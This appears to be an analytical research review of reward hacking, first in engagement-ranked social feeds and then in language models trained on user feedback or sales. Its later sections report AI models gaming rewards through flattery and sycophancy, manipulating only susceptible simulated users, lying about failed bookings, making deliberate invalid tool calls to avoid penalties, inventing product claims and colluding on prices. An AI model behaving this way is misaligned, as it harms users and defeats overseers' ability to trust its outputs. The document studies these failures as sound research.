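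The results do not support the claim that feedback reduced reward hacking. If the policy had exploited the reward model, the model's scores would have risen without a matching improvement in user behavior, and the report does not compare the two. User behavior improved under both rewards, and time in the app rose by almost the same amount. On Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app, the reward model increased watch time more (0.50% compared with 0.17%). The clearest difference is that each reward mainly increased what it measured. The reward model, which combined several goals, increased comments and likes more, while the feedback reward increased time in the app slightly more.

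The claim is right about one part of the error. If R is the reward model's score, its total error can be split as

R − V = (R − U) + (U − V).

Using real behaviour removes the first part, the difference between predicted and actual engagement, but leaves the second. The first row of the table may be an example of the second: without a reward model, watch time rose by 1% while people viewed fewer videos and wrote 5% fewer comments. Adding the recommender's own data reversed these losses, so fresh feedback on its own choices seems to matter more than whether the reward comes from a model.

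Even this conclusion is uncertain. The second and fourth rows describe the same training setup, yet comments rose by 6.4% in one test and 0.9% in the other. The report gives no margins of error, and such a large difference between two tests of the same setup makes the smaller differences in the table hard to trust.

Kuaishou deployed the version trained on feedback alone. In a one-week test, time in the app rose by 0.467% on the main Kuaishou app and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, while a measure of how often users returned within seven days rose by only 0.069% and 0.034%. In another test, where the new model handled every request, comments increased by 29% on the main app, but views of new videos fell by 45% there and by 37% on Kuaishou Lite.

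This decline was spread across a great many new videos rather than caused by a few extreme ones, and creators had no part in it. The model may have recommended new videos less because it had little feedback on them, which then left it with even less. But the second version of OneRec also has a different architecture, so the reward may not be the cause. The report calls the decline a critical challenge. The full harm would appear only if creators who could not find an audience stopped uploading, which would take far longer than a week.

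## What optimizing reactions, comments and reshares did to social feeds

Because people pass posts on to each other, total views and shares have much heavier tails than clicks or the time each viewer spends. If heavy-tailed error does damage in any recommender system, it should do so in feeds that reward reshares, comments and reactions. Most of the evidence comes from Facebook and Twitter, which became X in July 2023.

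### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), the head of Facebook's News Feed announced that the feed would favor posts that start conversations between people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe how the company scored posts for this. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It called the total "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

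The company had some reason to think that MSI approximated value. According to KEYT, the company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used the answers to check and adjust the weights. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But the survey could only cover interactions people had before anyone wrote posts to earn points.

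BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook later in 2018 that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti had a stake in this, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

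Facebook's own researchers similarly found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they have reason to blame an algorithm for their tone. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that count began in the fall of 2017, before the ranking change and just after clashes over Catalan independence.

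By Facebook's main measures, the change worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Yet in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Dependence between error and value would produce this pattern, because arguments also generate the actions that were worth the most points.

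### The angry reaction

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted every emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that it showed a stronger response. But an angry reaction could mean that the reader hated the post. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to express dislike with the angry reaction, although doing so led Facebook to show them more posts of the same kind.

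In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. A proposal to give these reactions less weight circulated that July, but Facebook dropped it at the last minute. In 2020 the company cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. The published accounts give no percentages for these effects.

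Reaction counts help explain why the correction had so little downside. In 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three. But on a post with 1,000 likes and 1,000 angry reactions, they would have supplied five-sixths. A signal that adds little to the total metric can therefore still determine which posts rank first.

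Facebook also removed a cruder exploit around this time. People had been pushing posts up the feed with single-character comments, such as a full stop, each of which counted as 15 likes.

Andy Stone, a spokesman for the company, now called Meta, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization in some ways, and that Facebook has a team to find and reduce the harm. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said that the company limits posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Stone is right that the documents can't show what divided whole societies, but the researchers made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers had noticed.

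### Rewarding long chains of reshares

One part of Facebook's formula, "downstream MSI", came close to the unlimited rewards in the theory. It raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people would comment on the post or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. If this prediction estimated a total, it had no fixed limit, unlike the points for a viewer's own reshare.

In the earlier model of sharing chains, each share leads to R more on average. If a reshare is worth 30 points, the chain it starts is worth 60 points when R is 0.5 and 3,000 when R is 0.99. Rewarding the whole chain therefore magnifies any small increase in R caused by outrage.

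In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When its integrity team proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg said he would not launch the extension if it meant a material loss of MSI, the metric that had caused the problem. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

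*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, describes three ways to slow chains of reshares in countries at risk of violence. Facebook could limit posts that were moving quickly from one resharer to the next, demote reshares of reshares, or stop using predictions of downstream shares in ranking all posts. The planned test would cover 4% of users in most of these countries for a month. Staff wrote that all three measures had "proven effects" on misinformation and that demoting reshares of reshares had reduced inflammatory posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but the post gives no figures for either claim.

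These measures can single out viral posts without judging their content, which mattered in countries where Facebook's classifiers missed a lot. A demotion would therefore affect a viral charity appeal as much as a viral rumor. In the model above, a fraction R of all reshares are reshares of reshares, so demoting those would affect 20% of reshares when R is 0.2 and 95% when R is 0.95.

### Ranking scores in the billions

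In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but Merrill and Oremus report that a few scored as high as a billion. Those posts were surely not worth millions of times as much as an ordinary one, so nearly all of such a score must be error.

A feed depends only on the order of the scores, so an enormous score by itself does no more harm than one just high enough to put the post first. Enormous scores became a problem because Facebook's main safeguard was to cut a suspect post's score in half. A post that scored a billion still had more than enough to rank first after the cut, and one employee wrote that they were worried the demotions of civic posts weren't working.

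This kind of safeguard works less well when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose 1,000 posts compete for a place in someone's feed. If their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, the top post typically scores about 610, and halving its score moves it to the middle of the ranking. If the scores follow a power law with index 1.5, halving any post's score multiplies the share of posts above it by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the top post would fall only to third or fourth place.

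Facebook's weight for live video caused a similar problem. To encourage people to stream, the company let this weight go as high as 600. According to an internal document, this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the company capped the weight at 60.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

The Facebook documents rarely compare the new ranking with an alternative. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) does so for Twitter, which ranked tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, and Twitter's API to get the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users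 then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

Of the political tweets that the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 44% of the selected tweets and 37% of the chronological ones. The selected tweets also left readers with a worse opinion of the other side.

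An earlier version of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the full distribution of answers about how angry the writers of political tweets seemed.

| Anger | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 47.9% | 37.7% | 0.79 |
| Slightly | 18.2% | 17.1% | 0.94 |
| Somewhat | 15.2% | 18.2% | 1.20 |
| Moderately | 12.1% | 16.7% | 1.38 |
| Extremely | 6.6% | 10.3% | 1.56 |

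The ratio rises steadily with the level of anger, by 13% to 27% at each step. Exponential tilting towards anger would produce a similar pattern. The ranking shifted the whole distribution towards anger instead of adding a few furious tweets to an otherwise normal feed, although a five-point scale can't show differences among the angriest tweets.

Users were also less happy with the political tweets the ranking chose. They did not want to see 22% of them, compared with 16% of those in the chronological feed. Across all subjects, however, the unwanted share was 13% in both feeds, and users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher on average. If Twitter had checked only average satisfaction, its ranking would have looked like a small improvement.

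Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So users' stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of value if the designers care about how people treat each other. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study captured only the top of each feed at a few moments.

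### Why replies are a poor signal

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted were negatively correlated with the users' own, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

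| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost what they agree with but often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight if every other action were a like. The ranking may then show people more posts they object to, leading them to reply more.

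This would also explain why, in Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, the ranking raised the share of far-right tweets among the political tweets shown to left-leaning users from 2.3% to 6.2%, and the share of far-left tweets among those shown to right-leaning users from 4.1% to 8.2%. But the evidence for the mechanism is thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 actions from 149 people, only about 65 of which were replies, and they say an experiment must still test whether replies cause the mismatch.

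### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested whether removing engagement ranking from Facebook and Instagram would make people better off. They gave some users chronological feeds, removed most reshares for others, and showed a third group fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, even though the chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms.

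For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who had previously used the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed changed neither their opinions nor the accounts they followed. Neither switch changed polarization.

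Their explanation is that people start to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, in this case mostly conservative activists, and keep following them after the ranking is switched off. A test that only switches a ranking off would miss this effect. But the people who used the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they may have reacted differently than other users would. A change in opinion is also not in itself a loss of value, and the researchers did not ask users whether they were glad of the change.

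The likes in the two feeds are more informative about tails. Gauthier and colleagues collected about 269,000 posts from each.

| Likes per post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 4 | 174 | 44 |
| Median | 40 | 933 | 23 |
| Third quartile | 342 | 8,197 | 24 |
| Mean | 2,781 | 13,212 | 4.8 |
| Maximum | 1,700,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 |

Likes are spread extremely unequally across posts in both feeds, but the ranking mostly replaced posts that few people had liked with posts that thousands had liked, rather than finding ever more extreme posts. A recommender can only choose from posts people have already written, so it can't go beyond the most popular post of the day. A language model that writes its own posts isn't limited to an existing set.

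The largest of the new experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested alternatives to engagement ranking. For up to six months, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or changed them in one of five ways. One version moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X had found a reduction of 2.1 points.

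The changes reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. So X's ranking was not maximizing these users' time, and X could have removed some of the ranking's error without losing engagement, as with Facebook's angry reaction. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues could change only desktop feeds, which probably made all the effects smaller.

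These experiments are good evidence that a few months of a different feed has little effect on the average user's politics, but weaker evidence about the harms that Facebook's researchers described. Each experiment changed the feeds of a small group while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else, so it could not show what publishers and parties would post if everyone's ranking changed. Averages can also miss rare harm: if a feed seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a study of 9,386 people would include about one of them. In more artificial controlled experiments, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that the combination of rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

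### How much comes from a few accounts

Harm could also be concentrated in a few accounts, even if their individual posts are unremarkable. In the Twitter audit, Elon Musk, who owned the company, wrote 1,387 of the tweets the ranking selected, or about 8%, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. His gain was two-thirds of the next 24 accounts' combined gain. The news site Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the outlier came from a company decision, not from optimizing engagement.

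Apart from Musk's, the gains were much more even. The second most amplified account gained 144 tweets, and others gained between 48 and 119. News agencies and newspapers lost the most, with Reuters falling from 532 tweets to 14, partly because they post often, which helps an account only in a chronological feed.

Stray and colleagues cite several studies finding that most people rarely see misleading or untrustworthy content. If so, a ranking fault that promotes such content affects a minority of users heavily and the rest hardly at all. It is less clear who supplies the engagement that promotes it. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the other political side get more engagement, but lacked the data to tell whether it came from many people or from a small, very active group. The partisanship of Facebook's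 most active accounts, mentioned earlier, suggests that it came from a small group.

### Comparing the recommender cases

The times to correction run from the adoption of the metric or weight to the first major change.

| Metric | Exploit or fault | Reported size | Where the harm was | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, YouTube | misleading thumbnails | views fell 20% after the change | spread over many videos | at least a year |
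| Watch time, YouTube | padded and tabloid videos | demoting tabloid content raised watch time 0.5% | spread over many videos | about 3 years |
| Angry reactions, Facebook | posts that provoke anger | 429 million reactions a week | misinformation and toxic posts | about 3 years |
| Comments and reshares, Facebook | attacks and divisive posts | one party's posts went from 50% to 80% negative | spread over publishers and parties | about 2 years, for civic and health posts |
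| Live video, Facebook | low-quality viral videos | weight of up to 600 likes | several videos | until January 2021 |
| Uncapped scores, Facebook | demotions that had no effect | scores up to a billion, average a few hundred | a few posts | not reported |
| Engagement, Twitter | angry political tweets | 62% angry, against 52% | spread over political tweets | none reported |

Most of these cases fit the pattern in which the metric's error depends on the content's true value. Misleading thumbnails, padding, angry reactions and hostile replies all earned a modest excess reward many times over, because the quality that made them worse also raised their scores. Capping extreme values would not have helped with any of them. Changing what the metric counted did help, for example by using watch time instead of views or giving anger zero points.

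Only the uncapped scores are a clear case of heavy-tailed error, and a cap would have been enough to prevent it. The live videos may be another case, since a few of them caused the harm, but nobody has published the distribution of their scores.

Downstream MSI combines the two. The reward may overrate an inflammatory post only slightly for each person who sees it, but the total error is that amount multiplied by the size of the audience. If audiences follow a power law with an index of 1.5, as views of Snap's stories did, and the error per viewer doesn't shrink as the audience grows, the total error has a tail at least as heavy as the audience's. Facebook's "bad for the world" surveys, described earlier, suggest that the error per viewer grows with the audience. A reward for everything that happens further down the chain leaves this error unbounded, unlike a reward for each viewer's own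 reaction.

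## What happens when language models are trained on user signals and sales

Language models can exploit a metric more than recommenders can, because they can write whatever earns the most reward. So far, most developers have trained on signals with an obvious maximum, such as a heart, a thumbs-up or an accepted line of code. Their results are good evidence about error that depends on true value, but they rarely show what happens when the reward has no upper limit.

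### Hearts for Meta's assistant

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, and they do so about once in 1,000 replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply gets a heart. They then trained the chatbot on this prediction, which cannot exceed one, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and also stay longer.

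A live test compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, with at least a million prompts each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Rise in predicted probability of a heart | | 18% | 33% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

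The exploit was saying goodbye, because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user kept typing gibberish, it answered with a farewell each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

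Yet goodbyes explain little of the gain. In a million replies, the version with the highest weight used "bye" about 21,000 more times than the baseline. If replies with a goodbye get two hearts per 1,000 instead of one, the extra goodbyes account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer reply may really be better.

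The change also seems to have made answers less helpful, since the helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28. On the scale that such reward models use, this drop means that a typical baseline answer would win about 56% of comparisons with a typical new one.

The heart predictor was fairly accurate, since real hearts rose by 10% and 28% where it had predicted 18% and 33%. So most of the error came from the difference between earning a heart and giving a good answer. This kind of error also remained when Kuaishou trained its recommender on real behavior. Han and colleagues found that the predictor was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals a low score, because users seldom reward refusals.

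### Meta's chat characters

In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) set out to increase engagement itself. The paper describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging.

After the public launch, the team tested each new version on live users for a week, using two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in which a user was active, averaged over users, so no user can contribute more than 1 to the average. Engagement depth is the average total engagement of active users, with no limit on how much one user can contribute. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

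Version 12 was the exception, with breadth rising by only 0.05% and depth falling by 2.9%. But on user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the reward model, much as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but in a live product.

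The change must have affected a large share of replies. If version 12 changed a fraction f of its replies, and each of those won its comparison while the others won half the time, the win rate would be (1 + f)/2. A win rate of 70.7% therefore requires f to be at least 41%. A few replies with enormous scores would barely have moved the win rate. The most visible change was a surge in emojis, but emojis are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the surge had begun in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

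The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. This check is sensible for general changes, but it would miss an exploit that affects one reply in 1,000, because such an exploit can raise the win rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. The KL penalty might not limit long-term drift, because it measured the distance from a moving average of earlier checkpoints.

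The team also trained models to predict user signals, such as whether someone continues the conversation within ten minutes or gives a thumbs-up. It decided that these models were too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and rate only the final answer, so a model of thumbs-up ratings favors long answers over questions.
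- They tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the model also favors flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, which lets the model score the topic instead of the reply.
- Ratings often reflect how the earlier conversation went rather than the quality of the last reply.

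These biases all make the error depend on the kind of reply, even without extreme values. The team therefore used predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up ratings only to help select examples for supervised training.

Better reward models may not remove every unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model was imitating the style of the earlier conversation.

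Depth is the measure most likely to have a heavy tail, but the report gives only its average. If 1% of users accounted for a fifth of all engagement, doubling their use alone would raise depth by 20%. We can't tell from the published increases whether most people chatted a little more or a few chatted far more. The difference matters because the heaviest users may be the ones harmed by more engagement.

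### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added as a reward. The update also changed the use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreement. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term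 feedback. OpenAI published no comparison with the same update without the ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The A/B test measured approval, which flattery raises, so it had the same error as the reward.

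A single rating is bounded, and the exploit was a general change in manner, but the harm may still have had a heavy tail. A model can earn one thumbs-up for agreeing with someone about a dinner plan, which does almost no harm, or for encouraging a person in crisis to act on an impulse, which could do a great deal. OpenAI gave no figures on how often serious harm occurred.

### Models that manipulate only susceptible users

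Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of harm in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the conversations these users rated best and worst. In one setting, users wanted a chatbot therapist to support their drug use, theft or violence, and rated it highly when it did. In another, a tool for booking trips failed, but users could not see the error.

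The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the therapy users and telling travelers that their bookings had succeeded.

Few real users would reward a therapist for such advice, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave everyone else normal advice. It recognized them from background details that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result held even when the details did not suggest either trait. As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty treats a group the same way however small it is.

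Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish this model from the original. Random checks could miss the problem too, because a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no susceptible user.

The researchers tried to reduce the harmful advice by making ordinary safety data up to 75% of the training mix. This did little to reduce it but improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of traveling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

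The experiments show that a fairly simple training method can find a small group of users who reward manipulation, even though each successful manipulation gets no more than an ordinary good rating. They can't show how many people would reward it, because no real users took part and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies could get the best ratings.

### Competing for simulated audiences

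In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, a Qwen and a Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and the models trained on the winning messages. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons for its choices.

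The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained model won 56.3% of head-to-head comparisons with the untrained one; there were no actual purchases. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the abstract's election figures combine different models as well. The table groups results by model and uses only the training method that included the audience's reasons.

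| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The test set has 1,024 products, so Llama's increase in misleading sales pitches is only about three pitches, which could easily be chance. Chance could not easily explain Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and also won more often, so popularity can increase without more deception. Still, nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight moved in the harmful direction, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

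The falsehoods were often mundane. One trained model made up that a watch case was silicone, and one post raised a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. Neither would produce an extreme value of the metric, because a message can do no more than win the vote.

When real people judged the pitches, those from the trained Llama model won 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. This is evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive, but the comparisons didn't test what would happen after a purchase, when a buyer finds that the case isn't silicone and returns it.

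### Code that users accept or reject

Programmers give more informative feedback, because they have to live with the code they accept. Cursor, a code editor, uses this feedback to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

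0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, which raises the ceiling.

The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the gain in acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which helps them if unwanted suggestions are distracting. Cursor reported no exploit.

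Training Composer, Cursor's coding agent, was harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, with rewards based on how users responded to the last one. In an A/B test, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

The model also learned two exploits. Training at first discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward.

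Both exploits avoided a loss rather than producing an enormous gain, so capping high rewards would not have helped. They were also common enough for routine monitoring to catch. Questions became too frequent here and too rare in Meta's assistant because each reward gave them the wrong value.

The Composer team argues that real users make cheating harder, and that every exploit acts as a bug report. This is true of exploits that frustrate users or appear in the monitoring data. The argument is weaker for flattery, which users in OpenAI's test seemed to like.

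Other developers have changed the metric. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on acceptance rates could lead its Copilot assistant to favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also began optimizing for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. This count is probably closer to real value, but it can take larger values than acceptance and it rewards length. An early version of Copilot's reinforcement learning produced long completions with too many comments. However, GitHub describes the reward for that version in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the problem may not have come from live signals.

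*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding assistant without a reward. It records the code that developers at Tencent end up keeping where the assistant made a suggestion, then trains the assistant to produce that code. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model has no score to inflate, and one strange outcome counts as only one example. But the method needs users to correct the model's work themselves, which customers don't do with a shop's sales pitches.

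### Training on sales and profit

Companies have begun to train language models on sales to real customers, but mostly on whether a sale happened rather than how large it was. *SalesLoop* updates its ranking of sales leads every month, based on which leads became customers within 30 days. About 1.5% did, so the reward for a success is about 67 times the average reward, and no reward can be larger.

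The closest real counterpart to the shop's assistant is Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes how Tannenbaum's company trained it. The model first learned to imitate sellers. Then, among messages sent at similar points in different conversations, training favored those that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy over those that came before a stall or an exit. A $20 sale and a $20,000 booking could therefore count equally.

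The company tested Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors, some of whom saw a general-purpose model or no agent. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who used the chat, Javo converted 21.6% more into customers or leads than the general-purpose model did with the same tools. Returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance.

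The vendor was testing its own product, but it measured revenue with some care, subtracting refunds and cancellations for 30 days after the trial and capping each visitor's revenue at the pre-trial 99.9th percentile. Because of the cap, the results don't show how far the largest orders exceeded it, and a heavy-tailed error would matter most in those orders. A filter also checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, which would have blocked some of the easiest lies. The trial is therefore encouraging evidence for a bounded reward with safeguards, but not for raw revenue.

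Researchers have trained models on profit only in simulations. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model learned to negotiate with buyers. Its reward depended on the seller's surplus and on whether it obeyed constraints. Its average reward rose from −0.329 to 0.407, higher than GPT-5.4's 0.309. At first it closed fewer deals, because it had learned to refuse low offers. Refusing them helps the seller, but some of the extra surplus comes from the buyers, and a designer who also cares about buyers would count that part as error.

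Sellers can also raise profits at customers' expense by colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language models to trade or set prices in simulated markets. Each model learned strategies that the other models' behavior rewarded, but only if it readily tried them. High prices could be a habit rather than collusion, so the researchers forced some models to deviate and checked whether the others punished them.

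Some harmful strategies are common, unlike those so rare that training may never find them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulated cases in which a company owed a customer something. Before any further training, a small Llama model reached the company's preferred outcome in 10% of the dialogues, and a judge model found lies in 30%. Making a 10% outcome certain takes a divergence of only ln(10), or about 2.3 nats.

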